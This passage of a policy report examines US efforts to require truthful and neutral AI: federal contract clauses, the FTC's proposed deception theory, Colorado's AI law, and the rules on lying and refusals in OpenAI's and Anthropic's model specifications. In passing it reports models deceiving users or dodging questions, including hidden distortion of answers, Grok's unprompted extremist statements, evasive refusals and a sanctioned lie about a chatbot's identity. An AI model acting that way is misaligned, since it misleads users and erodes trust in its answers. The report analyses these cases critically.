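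Contractors must test for bias, with paired prompts where feasible, and verify every year that the system still complies. If the government "reasonably determines" that a contractor has materially failed to comply, it can demand a plan to correct the problem. If the plan fails, it can withhold payment, suspend parts of the system, record the failure in the contractor's performance history or end the contract. The clause does not yet apply to the contracts under which outside organisations run most of the department's national laboratories, because the department is still working out how to apply the policy to research.

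The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the whole federal government, took longer and changed its position. Its March 2026 draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, contained both principles but left out the exception for visible or prompted judgments. Under the draft, the government could test a model at any time with its own benchmarks, without having to show them to the vendor.

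The draft also stated that a system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the vendor's discretionary policies. The Chinese standards set a minimum refusal rate for certain questions, whereas GSA wanted to stop companies from choosing their own refusals. The draft did not require vendors to retrain a model or change its weights, so they would presumably have had to switch off a filter or rewrite a system prompt, but could have kept refusals that post-training had put into the weights.

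Industry objected strongly. GSA's revised draft of June 2026 capped what a vendor could owe for decommissioning and required written notice and a chance to correct problems before termination, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies still raising major objections in August, some of them to the unbiased AI principles, as Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*.

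The final version took effect on 19 October 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes the changes. The ban on partisan or ideological judgments is gone. Contractors must use "reasonable efforts" to make the model prioritise accuracy and objectivity, and the model must still acknowledge uncertainty. A vendor's decommissioning bill can't exceed 25% of the affected order. But the government may still test for bias, truthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content", and it can suspend use of the model at any time. Will's article does not mention the ban on refusals. The clause overrides any conflicting vendor terms, and its wording may change again because a formal rulemaking will follow, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), by the law firm Wiley.

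Under the final clause, a contractor must also tell the government within seven days about any change that materially increases a model's bias or makes its outputs less truthful. These notices would be good evidence for distinguishing value drift from deliberate changes, but they go to the government, not the public.

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered benchmarks for "model objectivity" as a primary criterion for buying AI, and said the Pentagon must not use models with ideological "tuning". A critic quoted in the R Street Institute's *Tech leader* asked what objectivity means when a model is assessing an adversary's intentions. *Governance as a "Blocker"*, a commentary on the Pentagon's strategy, also objects that the criterion is undefined. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reported that on 20 October 2026 the department sent its buyers templates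 for applying the two principles and told them that compliance was mandatory. Each part of the department can adapt the wording to its own purchases.

The same policy has therefore produced quite different duties.

| Document | What neutrality requires | Exception for judgments that users can readily see |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, July 2025 | No manipulation in favour of ideological dogmas "such as DEI" | Yes |
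| OMB memorandum, December 2025 | The same, without naming DEI | Yes |
| GSA draft, March 2026 | The same, naming DEI | No |
| Energy Department clause, May 2026 | No promoting or disadvantaging any party, ideology or viewpoint by default | No |
| GSA final clause, October 2026 | No stated duty, but the government may test for "unsolicited ideological content" | Not applicable |

No agency appears to have publicly refused or ended a contract because a model violated either principle. This is only weak evidence that the principles have no effect, because agencies seldom explain publicly why a bid failed, and a vendor can adjust its model before anyone complains. The best-known clash between a developer and a federal buyer, the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, began over the limits Anthropic had set on military uses of its models, not over either principle. The Pentagon still listed Anthropic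 as a supply chain risk in September 2026, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026). The following month, GSA expanded its own agreement with the company, as FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026) reported.

### Both principles applied to one question

Suppose an official at the Energy Department asks a model whether human activity is the main cause of global warming since the nineteenth century. The evidence favours the position most Democratic politicians take. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, estimated in 2021 that humans had caused about 1.07°C of warming, essentially all of the warming observed. Trump told the United Nations in September 2025 that climate change was a "con job".

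The table applies the rules to three possible answers.

| Answer | Truth-seeking | Neutrality in the executive order | Neutrality in the Energy clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes. Humans have caused essentially all of it." | Met | Met: the answer follows the evidence | Doubtful: it disadvantages a viewpoint |
| "Experts are divided between human and natural causes." | Violated: the uncertainty is invented | Violated if the developer built this in to please one side | Apparently met |
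| "Yes, so Congress should tax carbon." | Met in the first half; the rest is not a factual claim | Violated if the developer built in the recommendation | Violated |

A plain factual answer satisfies both principles as the order words them. Training a model to follow the evidence isn't manipulation, even if one party prefers the results. False balance violates both principles, provided it was introduced deliberately. The principles conflict if neutrality means that an answer can't help one viewpoint more than another, as the Energy clause can be read to require. The same conflict would arise if the evidence favoured Republicans.

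The requirement to acknowledge uncertainty helps to locate the conflict but does not remove it. Scientists are still uncertain how much the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. The likely range is 2.5 to 4°C, and a calibrated model would give that range. The main cause of the warming so far is much better established. A model that hedged equally on both questions would look modest but be badly calibrated on one of them.

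Under the executive order, the heads of agencies, who answer to the president, decide which information is "reliable". The Energy clause leaves the decision to "the Government", which in practice means a contracting officer. A vendor that lost its contract could appeal to a board of contract appeals or the Court of Federal Claims, and a judge might then have to rule on whether an answer about the climate was truthful. Few companies would want to be the test case, because changing the answer is cheaper than going to court.

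### The Missouri letters

An official can mistake an opinion for a fact, as Andrew Bailey, then the Republican attorney general of Missouri, did in July 2025, about two weeks before Trump signed the order. Bailey wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta about a test in which someone had asked six chatbots to rank the last five presidents from best to worst on antisemitism. Bailey said three put Trump last and one refused to answer. He called the question a straightforward historical one and the answers deeply misleading. He demanded internal documents and suggested that the companies might have broken the state's consumer protection law.

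Trump's place in a ranking on antisemitism depends partly on judgment. He moved the US embassy in Israel to Jerusalem, and his administration brokered agreements between Israel and several Arab states. He also dined with Nick Fuentes, a white nationalist who denies the Holocaust. A model can get these facts right or wrong, but people can disagree about how much each should count and whether policy towards Israel belongs in the ranking at all. Bailey could reasonably have complained that the chatbots gave a ranking without reasons, which presents an opinion as a finding. Instead, he treated Trump's position in the list as the error, which implies that a correct list exists.

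Bailey was using state law, and Missouri wasn't buying anything, so his letters don't show how federal agencies will behave. The federal order might protect such a ranking, because its neutrality principle permits judgments the user prompted. But the truth-seeking principle covers requests for "analysis" as well as for facts, and an official who shared Bailey's view could use that word to challenge the ranking as untruthful.

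### Disclosure or pressure

Defenders of the federal policy can point out that the order directs OMB to avoid being too prescriptive and to let vendors meet the neutrality principle's transparency requirement by disclosing system prompts, specifications or evaluations. The order also states that the government should be reluctant to regulate how models on the private market work. *In Bid to Ban Woke AI, White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, an article by lawyers on Mondaq, notes that OMB's guidance does not prohibit any particular model and only requires vendors to explain how they built, trained and modified theirs. On this reading, a developer can keep whatever values it likes as long as the buyer can see them. Any large customer might ask for the same, and the public would benefit if developers published more of this material.

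This case is strong when applied to OMB's memorandum. The US approach does differ from China's, since none of the US documents prescribes an answer to any question.

Critics reply that disclosure settles only half of the matter. The order lets vendors use it to comply with the neutrality principle but not with the duty to be truthful, and officials decide whether a vendor has met that duty. The Energy clause supports the critics' argument because it regulates the answers themselves. GSA's final clause is less open to their criticism. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) reports that Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, greeted it with "Hallelujah" and said the changes reflected how "unworkable" the original requirement was. But Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, worried that "unsolicited ideological content" could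 come to mean whatever the government had decided to call ideological. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, another advocacy group, said the pared-back clause was a better balance but still left an official some room to "force the hand of a vendor".

The effect of such pressure depends on how a company responds. It could give the government a separate system prompt, which would leave other customers' answers unchanged. If it instead changes the post-training of the model it sells to everyone, a federal contract term also affects the answers given to people who have never dealt with the government. Developers have reasons beyond procurement to keep officials happy. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model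 Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) examines the episode.

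## The dispute over what counts as a truthful output in American law

Contract rules affect only companies that sell to the government, but consumer protection law covers almost every company that sells AI products to Americans. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the agency that enforces that law nationally, proposed to treat some hidden steering of AI models as deception. It also argued that federal law overrides state laws that require such steering.

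### From "truthful outputs" to "suppression of accuracy"

The proposal began with Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, which President Trump signed on 11 December 2025. Section 7 directed the FTC to explain when federal law overrides, or "preempts", state laws that "require alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models". According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the order used Colorado's AI Act as its example, on the grounds that the Act might force models to "produce false results".

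The phrase "truthful outputs" implies that a model's answers were true before the state intervened. If they were false, the state's changes may correct them. Other outputs, such as a ranking of job applicants, depend partly on judgment, so a state can change them without making anything false.

The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) appeared on 1 July, more than three months after the order's 90-day deadline. The commissioners voted 2–0 to release it for public comment, and comments closed on 31 July. The FTC does not appear to have issued a final version. Even a final statement would only explain how the agency interprets existing law, and courts could disagree.

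### The FTC's argument

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". A company deceives consumers if it says, omits or does something likely to mislead a reasonable person about a matter that affects their choices. *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, an analysis by the law firm Steptoe, sets out in six steps how the FTC applies this test to AI.

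1. AI companies tell consumers, "explicitly and implicitly", that their systems aim for the best output that technology and resources allow.
2. Consumers therefore expect accuracy unless the company tells them otherwise.
3. A company that steers its model towards an undisclosed aim defeats that expectation.
4. The difference matters to consumers, because they rely on the answers.
5. A company that steers its model to comply with a state law is still deceiving people.
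6. A state law that requires deception conflicts with section 5, so the state law gives way.

The FTC's theory targets deliberate design and excludes hallucinations, the false statements that models produce because of technical limitations. One of the FTC's examples is a company that secretly trains a model to distort factual answers in order to correct "historical injustices". Another, according to Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy*, is a model that avoids politically sensitive topics without telling users, so the theory covers some evasions as well as falsehoods.

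### What companies promise and what consumers expect

The FTC's evidence for the first step includes xAI's description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion for unfiltered answers" and Anthropic's claim that it trained Claude to be "safe, accurate, and secure". The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research group generally wary of regulation, replied that the companies also publish clear warnings. OpenAI states that accuracy "will never reach 100%", and xAI tells users in Grok's terms not to rely on its outputs as truth. ICLE added that a court might dismiss "truth-seeking" as puffery, a boast too vague to count as a promise.

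These warnings are a weaker defense against the FTC's case than they seem, because users learn from them that a model makes mistakes, but not that its developer has deliberately distorted some of its answers. Similarly, a shop that warns customers its scales may be inaccurate still can't secretly set them to overcharge.

There is less evidence about what consumers expect. The FTC cites one AI developer's finding that people accept outputs without checking them more than 90% of the time. Three digital rights groups, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026), objected in a joint comment that the FTC had no survey or complaint data showing what consumers expect. The 90% figure is decent evidence that people rely on the answers and that hidden distortions could matter to them, but it doesn't show what they believe about a developer's aims.

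The three groups also argued that accuracy has no single measure. They said it is easy to define for a model that diagnoses disease from scans with known results, harder for one that assesses job applications, and "incoherent" for a language model's behaviour as a whole. The FTC accepts that AI systems balance accuracy against clarity, relevance and other goals. This is a good reason not to have a general accuracy standard for chatbots, but individual facts in an answer can still be right or wrong, as the groups accept. They give the winner of the 2020 presidential election as an example of a fact that political officials won't admit.

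ICLE pointed out that, to prove the difference matters, the FTC would have to show that consumers would probably have chosen differently without the deception. It also argued that competition already pushes companies to correct bad answers, as when public criticism made Google quickly revise a chatbot that had produced ideologically slanted falsehoods. But users can only react to distortions they notice, and the FTC's complaint concerns hidden ones.

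### No model is unsteered

Critics' main technical objection is that developers steer every model. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2026), writing for the Democratic attorneys general of 20 states and the District of Columbia, argued that AI outputs are never inherently neutral, because developers choose the training data and then shape the answers in post-training. Some steering is plainly desirable, such as training a model to refuse to help build weapons of mass destruction. The law firm ZwillGen made a similar point in the title of its critique, *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026).

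The objection is a serious problem for the executive order's wording. If there is no unaltered model, nobody can identify an "alteration" by comparing a model's outputs with what it would have produced naturally. A model that has completed only its first stage of training can't serve as the baseline, because it imitates its training documents, including the false ones.

The lack of a neutral version of a model is less of a problem for the FTC, which needs only a gap between what a company leads people to expect and what it secretly does. If a developer trains its model to deny a well-documented massacre and advertises the model as truthful, users can be deceived even though no neutral version ever existed. The digital rights groups themselves accept that a company may break ordinary deception law if it secretly builds a product that doesn't match its description.

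The FTC's supporters start from how much people now depend on AI systems. In *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, listed financial, legal and medical uses and concluded that the integrity of these systems had become a consumer protection issue. FDD thought the proposal overlooked a significant problem by focusing on what AI companies do intentionally. ICLE criticized much of the proposal but agreed that AI companies are generally subject to the FTC Act. It also agreed that one national policy might serve consumers and competition better than differing state rules, and that badly designed rules can restrict access to truthful information.

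Treating hidden aims as deception also has a precedent in advertising law. TechFreedom (2026), a technology policy group, noted that a chatbot's product recommendation may be deceptive advertising if a hidden financial interest is behind it. The FTC has long taken this view of search engines. A user misled by a hidden political aim might feel just as cheated, but American law protects political speech much more than advertising.

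### A loan model under Colorado's law

Colorado passed its AI Act in 2024 but replaced it in May 2026, weeks before it was due to take effect, as Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) describes. The original required companies to avoid outputs that might have a "disparate impact", meaning that they disadvantage one group even if nobody intended it. The new law, SB 26-189, applies from 1 January 2027 to automated tools that materially influence important decisions, including those about jobs, loans, housing and health care.

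Developers must supply documentation, and companies that use the tools must notify the people affected. If someone sues for discrimination under existing state law, the new law determines the developer's share of the fault. Developers are liable only for uses they intended, advertised, contracted for or otherwise supported. The FTC still objects that a developer could be liable for discrimination caused by a customer's use of its product, and might secretly distort outputs to avoid that risk.

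Suppose a lender in Denver buys a model that predicts each applicant's chance of repaying a loan. The lender approves everyone whose predicted chance is at least 80%, which is 60 of every 100 applicants in group A and 40 of every 100 in group B. The developer, worried about a lawsuit, considers four changes.

| Change | Effect on the predictions | Effect on the decisions | Is anyone told something false? |
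|---|---|---|---|
| Add records of rent paid on time | Probably more accurate | Some reliable tenants with little credit history now qualify | No |
| Stop using postcodes | Probably less precise, but can stay calibrated | Some applicants gain and others lose | No, unless the developer hides the change behind a claim of maximum accuracy |
| Advise the lender to approve everyone above 75% | None | More approvals in both groups, and more defaults | No |
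| Secretly report 70% chances in group B as 80% | Wrong for those applicants | More approvals in group B | Yes |

Whether a prediction is true is therefore a separate question from whether a lending decision is fair. The prediction concerns whether the applicant will repay. The decision also depends on how much risk the lender should accept and who should bear the harm from mistakes, which repayment data can't settle. Only the last change makes the model's output false, because the group B applicants whose scores were raised to 80% will repay only 70% of the time.

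The FTC is right that fairness can reduce accuracy, and the attorneys general went too far when they wrote that none of the changes companies make to comply with discrimination law does so. Suppose a lender's model uses postcodes and correctly gives 100 applicants a 90% chance of repaying and another 100 a 70% chance. Without postcodes, it might give all 200 an 80% chance. It would still be calibrated, because 160 of the 200 would repay, but the lender could no longer tell the safer half from the riskier half.

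The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* disputes the idea that efforts to remove bias make a system less accurate, and the FTC's critics are right that they often don't. A comment by the American Civil Liberties Union (2026) gives the example of a LinkedIn algorithm that promoted male candidates because they looked for jobs more aggressively, not because they were better qualified. Correcting for that would probably make the algorithm a better guide to who could do the job.

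Colorado's law, as the digital rights groups summarise it, doesn't require the secret change in the last row. If that change altered people's scores because of their race, it would probably be illegal discrimination itself.

### Whether a company can obey both laws

The FTC's critics mostly accept that obeying a state law is no defence to a charge of breaking a federal one, but they dispute that adjusting a model's output to prevent illegal discrimination would deceive consumers. The attorneys general argued that most people expect products to comply with the law, so such an adjustment wouldn't surprise them. The ACLU added that the FTC concedes that reasonable consumers don't expect output that the Constitution clearly doesn't protect, and argued that such output includes illegal discrimination.

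This works better for the first three changes to the loan model than for the last. A lender may expect its software to comply with discrimination law without expecting a figure labelled "chance of repayment" to measure something else.

The final step, that federal law overrides state law, is the weakest. Even without an explicit provision, federal law can override a state law if a company can't obey both, or if the state law obstructs Congress's purpose. ICLE knew of no state AI law that makes it impossible to comply with the FTC Act. It contrasted Colorado's law with a case about generic drugs, in which federal rules barred manufacturers from making label changes that state law required. The Denver lender's supplier could comply with both laws by making any of the first three changes and describing it honestly.

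The FTC could fall back on the argument about obstruction. Arnold & Porter suggest it might say that laws like Colorado's make hidden distortion more likely, because they push developers to alter outputs in ways that are hard to disclose fully. That would be a reason to watch for deception in Colorado, but it would not show that the law requires deception. ICLE also pointed out that the FTC Act has coexisted with state consumer protection laws for decades.

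A policy statement can't settle the matter anyway. The digital rights groups noted that the Federal Communications Commission issued a policy statement on internet access in 2005 and later tried to enforce its principles through an order against the cable company Comcast. A federal appeals court threw out the order in 2010 because policy statements "are not delegations of regulatory authority".

### The First Amendment

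The First Amendment to the US Constitution stops the government from restricting most speech, including many false statements. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court sided with a man who had falsely claimed to hold the country's highest military honour. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), it treated social media platforms as engaging in protected expression when they choose which posts to show, and said it was not the government's job "to decide what counts as the right balance of private expression".

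ICLE, the ACLU and the digital rights groups all argued that developers make similar editorial choices when they decide how a model should answer. The digital rights groups argued that few Americans would call it consumer protection if an agency told newspapers to change their editorial practices or print a prominent warning that they put ideology before accuracy.

The groups also doubted that officials would judge accuracy fairly. A World Health Organization committee reviewed 31 studies and five meta-analyses and concluded that the best evidence shows vaccines do not cause autism. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) now says that the statement that vaccines do not cause autism is "not an evidence-based claim". If the FTC followed the CDC, it could treat the better-supported answer as a distortion.

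According to Arnold & Porter, the FTC would probably reply that it is only policing misleading commercial statements, which this protection doesn't cover. This is a good answer when a company makes a specific false claim about its product, and ICLE and the digital rights groups both support such cases. It is less convincing when the supposed promise is only implied and the FTC has to examine the model's political answers to show that the company broke it.

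In a footnote that ICLE quotes, the FTC makes its own First Amendment argument that a state could not restrict truthful speech just because someone else might use it to discriminate. The ACLU replied that hiring or lending decisions are conduct, so a state can regulate the software that makes them. On the ACLU's view, Colorado can regulate the Denver loan model, but neither Colorado nor the FTC can dictate what a chatbot says about racism.

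ICLE cited *Zhang v. Baidu* (2014), in which a federal court in New York rejected a claim against a Chinese search engine accused of censoring pro-democracy material, because choosing results was an editorial judgment. If courts protect chatbot developers as strongly, the drawback is that the First Amendment could cover a company that builds the Chinese government's official answers into its model, as well as one that resists pressure from Washington. These precedents concern people, platforms and search engines, so how far they extend to AI models is still debatable.

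### What disclosure would cure

The FTC's proposal would let a company avoid liability by telling users that its model puts other aims ahead of what they asked for or would expect. The law firm BCLP, in *Ctrl Alt Deceive*, reads the proposal as mainly a demand for disclosure, not a ban on such steering. The notice would have to be prominent and persistent enough to change what users expect. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) notes that a disclaimer buried in the terms of service wouldn't be enough, and that more surprising steering would require a more prominent notice.

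Disclosure would end the deception but would not make the answers true, since a chatbot could announce that it follows a party line and still repeat falsehoods. Despite its title, the proposal is therefore closer to a demand for honest developers than for truthful models.

Disclosure also undermines the FTC's case against Colorado. Steptoe suggests that a company could obey both laws by displaying a clear notice that its system puts compliance with state law ahead of users' expectations of accuracy. If that works, the two laws don't conflict. But the FTC gives little guidance on wording, and Arnold & Porter says it is unclear whether a simple statement that outputs comply with discrimination law would be enough.

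The digital rights groups objected to the notice itself. The government can require companies to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about what they sell, and the groups thought that a model's existing system prompt might qualify. But a company that had to announce that it put ideology before accuracy would be endorsing the government's description of its values. In the loan example, "This score does not use postcodes" would be a factual notice, but saying that the score "sacrifices accuracy for equity" would make the company take a side in the argument.

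### Steering to please the federal government

The FTC's theory applies whatever the developer's motive, and the motives the FTC lists include public pressure over politically sensitive answers. Suppose a developer retrains its public chatbot to repeat the CDC's position on vaccines and autism, hoping to please federal officials, and doesn't tell users. If the FTC's first four steps are sound, this is also deception. A separate version made for a federal agency would be different, because the agency asked for the change and knows about it.

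The FTC is less likely to enforce the theory in such a case, because it would have to argue that another federal agency's position was inaccurate. FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson said in the agency's announcement that the final policy should advance Trump's goal of American dominance in AI. The budget office's memorandum M-26-04 has a similar gap, since its suggested questions don't cover changes made to please the federal government.

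The digital rights groups expect the FTC to favour the administration's allies. They point out that xAI's Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations in May 2025 and called itself "MechaHitler" that July, yet the FTC has not investigated the company. Both incidents happened before the FTC set out its theory, so they are limited evidence of how the agency would apply it. The groups also warn that a future commission with different politics could use the same powers against models' answers on climate science, vaccine safety or American history.

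## How developers have rewritten their rules on truth and neutrality

The FTC's theory of deception depends on a difference between what developers lead people to expect and what they train their models to do. Some developers publish their rules, so anyone can compare dated versions. OpenAI has the most detailed public record. It released the first version of its Model Spec in May 2024 and has revised it at least seven times since.

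### From a first draft to five values

In the May 2024 draft, OpenAI (2024) compared the model to a "talented, high-integrity employee" whose goals include being truthful, but the draft had no rule against lying. The firm rules listed in OpenAI's announcement covered matters such as privacy, copyright and obeying the law. Being objective and expressing uncertainty were among the defaults, which businesses and users could change.

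Another default was that the model should not try to change anyone's mind. In OpenAI's example, a user states that the Earth is flat, and the model replies that scientists agree it is roughly a sphere. If the user insists, the model should answer that everyone is entitled to their own beliefs and that it isn't there to persuade them. Nothing in that reply is false, but a user could easily think the model has conceded that the shape of the Earth is a matter of opinion.

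OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec in February 2025. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) presented the new version as a commitment to "intellectual freedom", the idea that people should be able to explore and debate any subject with AI "without arbitrary restrictions". In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz listed the new version's rules, including two that the first draft lacked, "Do not lie" and "No topic is off limits".

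The 27 October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) says that, on factual questions, the model should favour the positions with the strongest scientific support. On moral questions such as euthanasia, it should describe the main views without taking a side, unless the question concerns a fundamental violation of human rights such as slavery or genocide. Where there is no valid opposing view, it should avoid "false neutrality".

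Where views differ, the model should give each one attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support". The text doesn't specify which should count for more when the two conflict, as when a government has persuaded most of its citizens of a falsehood that no evidence supports.

| Subject | May 2024 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Objectivity | A default, with a separate default against changing minds | A default that only an explicit instruction can override |
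| Lying | No separate rule | "Do not lie", including by omission, unless explicitly instructed |
| Sensitive topics | No general rule | "No topic is off limits", a weak default |
| Uncertainty | A default to express it | A weak default to express it, usually in words and not percentages |

Most later revisions were smaller or concerned other subjects. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how closely models follow such documents, lists one in April 2025, and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe four more between September 2025 and August 2026. The August 2026 revision clarified how a model should handle a question with a false or unsupported premise. This matters for political questions because a model can avoid answering one by disputing a true premise, as a Chinese model did when it questioned whether Wei Jingsheng was a democracy activist.

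The latest version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced that the company had reorganised the document around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about, which is closer to honesty than to truthfulness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found them similar in philosophy and practice. The commitments that OpenAI calls "red lines" and the basic system for deciding whose instructions take priority had not changed.

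### Who can override which rule

That system gives every rule and instruction a level of authority. If two conflict, the model should follow the one with the higher level. OpenAI uses "developer" for a business that builds a product on its models, but this report uses "app maker" to avoid confusion with AI developers such as OpenAI.

| Level | Who can override a rule at this level | Example |
|---|---|---|
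| Root | Nobody, including OpenAI through a system message | Bans on helping with catastrophic harm |
| System | OpenAI, through a system message | Rules that vary with a user's age |
| Developer | OpenAI or the app maker | No regulated advice, such as personal legal advice |
| User | OpenAI, the app maker or the user, by explicit instruction | "Do not lie"; "Assume an objective point of view" |
| Guideline | The same three, and the context alone can be enough | "No topic is off limits"; "Express uncertainty" |

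The table's rules on truth and neutrality are all in the bottom two rows. Context can implicitly override a guideline. In OpenAI's example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly permits swearing. Similarly, a model in a homework app for young children could reasonably infer, without being told, that it should avoid some subjects, but it couldn't infer that it was allowed to lie.

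The spec does allow the model to lie when explicitly instructed to, though. In one of its examples, an app maker has built a chatbot called Fred on GPT-4 and doesn't want users to know. If a user asks, the model should reply that it isn't sure and is just a bot named Fred. OpenAI counts this reply as compliant because a model should obey app makers "without trying to police the truth". It adds that misleading people may break its usage policies. Since the model isn't meant to refuse, the safeguard against this kind of lie is that OpenAI might notice and punish the app maker.

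In September 2025, OpenAI renamed the top level of the hierarchy from Platform to Root and placed it above system messages, which had previously had the same authority. As a result, OpenAI's own messages could no longer override its most basic rules. But the rules on lying and objectivity are not at the Root level, so the change gave them no extra protection.

The guideline on uncertainty includes a ranking that has not changed since 2024. A confident right answer is best, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and, worst of all, a confident wrong answer. The order is sensible, but it doesn't determine how sure a model should be before it drops the hedge, because that depends on how much better each outcome is than the next. If the five outcomes score 2, 1, 0, −1 and −4 points, a model that is right with probability *p* will average 6*p* − 4 points from a confident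 answer and 2*p* − 1 from a hedged one. It should therefore be confident only if *p* is above 75%. If a confident wrong answer scores −10 instead of −4, the threshold rises to 90%, although the ranking is the same.

Under the October 2025 text, the model should also favor phrases such as "I think" over percentages unless someone asks for numbers. This probably makes conversations more natural, but it makes calibration harder to check because "I think" could mean 60% or 85%.

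### Local laws and national versions

OpenAI works directly with governments through a programme called OpenAI for Countries, whose first phase aims for ten projects with individual countries or regions. OpenAI reported in *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (February 2026) that governments consistently ask for AI they can build with the company, "not just systems translated into their language". It was piloting a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that incorporates the local curriculum, and exploring similar pilots elsewhere.

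A red line in the October 2025 spec limits such localized versions. It says that in consumer products such as ChatGPT, localization should never override any rule above the guideline level, "except as it relates to legal compliance". This leaves two gaps. Localization can override "No topic is off limits" even where no law requires silence, because that rule is only a guideline. Where a law does require silence, the exception also removes the protection for objectivity and for the rule against lying.

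The February 2026 statement narrows the second gap. In it, OpenAI promises that localization may affect language or tone but "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented". If the law forces OpenAI to omit something, ChatGPT will tell the user in each response what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the content. It will also identify anything OpenAI adds.

These promises cover what OpenAI provides "directly to consumers". For subscriptions run by organisations, the spec encourages administrators to follow the consumer commitments but does not require it. The Estonian pilot, the first national version, is part of ChatGPT Edu, which OpenAI sells to schools and universities, so the strongest promises appear to be optional for it. There is no sign that Estonia wants to hide anything from its students, who can also use the ordinary ChatGPT.

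In March 2026 OpenAI described the red line differently, as a commitment never to use system messages in products like ChatGPT "to intentionally compromise objectivity". This description omits the exception for legal compliance and mentions only system messages. OpenAI could change a model's answers through post-training without breaking the commitment as worded, although it would be training the model against its own published rule.

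### The Tiananmen example under a law that forbids the answer

The spec illustrates "No topic is off limits" with a user who asks for the story of Tiananmen Square. The right answer describes the protests and massacre of 1989 and adds that China censors discussion of them. OpenAI marks two other replies as violations. In one, the model says the subject is beyond its scope. In the other, it writes about the square's parades and monuments but never mentions 1989.

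If a country where OpenAI offers ChatGPT passed a law forbidding AI services to describe the massacre, OpenAI could write a system message for users there, train a local version or add a filter. The model might even apply the law without OpenAI telling it to, because root-level rules require it to avoid behaviour that would "violate laws". The next table applies OpenAI's published commitments to five replies in ChatGPT.

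| Reply | Without the law | With the law |
|---|---|---|
| A full account of 1989 | Right answer | Illegal |
| "A law here prevents me from describing what happened in 1989." | Violation: the claim is false and the refusal needless | Allowed |
| "Sorry, that's beyond my current scope." | Violation | Violation: the user doesn't learn why |
| A description of parades and monuments | Violation | Violation, unless the model discloses the omission |
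| "Reports of a massacre are untrue." | Violation | Unclear |

The February 2026 statement calls for the second reply. The user doesn't get the facts but learns that they are missing, and so can look elsewhere. This reply adds a reason to the open refusal that the Chinese tests reward for some questions.

The last row is unclear because it concerns a different kind of law, one that orders the model to deny the massacre. The February statement rules that out because a denial changes the substance of the facts. But the exception in the spec has no stated limit, and an explicit instruction from OpenAI overrides "Do not lie". The company might try to satisfy both texts by attributing the denial to the government and labelling it as an addition. If the law also banned the label, OpenAI would have to break its promise, break the law or leave the country.

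Users have less protection in apps that other companies build on OpenAI's models. The app maker can instruct the model to avoid discussing 1989 or to deny the massacre, and neither the notice nor the limit on localization applies. A separate red line still covers every deployment, with no exception for legal compliance. It forbids using OpenAI's models for "manipulation" or for "eroding participation in civic processes". A national chatbot that denied a massacre would arguably break this rule, but OpenAI would have to decide whether it did, and the government involved might also be its customer.

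### Anthropic's stricter rule on lying

Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026, replacing a much shorter list of principles from 2023. Its rules on lying differ from those in OpenAI's spec. Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone it talks to, including through white lies or misleading impressions built from true statements. Anthropic wants honesty to work almost like one of the constitution's absolute limits, though it isn't formally one.

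A business that uses Claude can give it another name and personality or tell it not to discuss certain subjects. But the business can't tell Claude to give users false information that could deceive them, and Claude should always be willing to tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't explain why. Under the hypothetical law on Tiananmen, Claude could openly refuse to discuss the massacre but could not deny it happened, whoever gave the instruction.

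The constitution also makes calibration part of honesty. Claude's confidence should follow the evidence and sound reasoning, even when this contradicts official scientific or government bodies. On vaccines and autism, for example, it should go by the studies, not the latest wording on the CDC's website. On politics, Anthropic wants Claude to be even-handed by default. It should use neutral terms, generally keep its opinions to itself, and represent the main views fairly where people disagree about values or the evidence is unclear. Where the evidence is clear, it should state the facts plainly.

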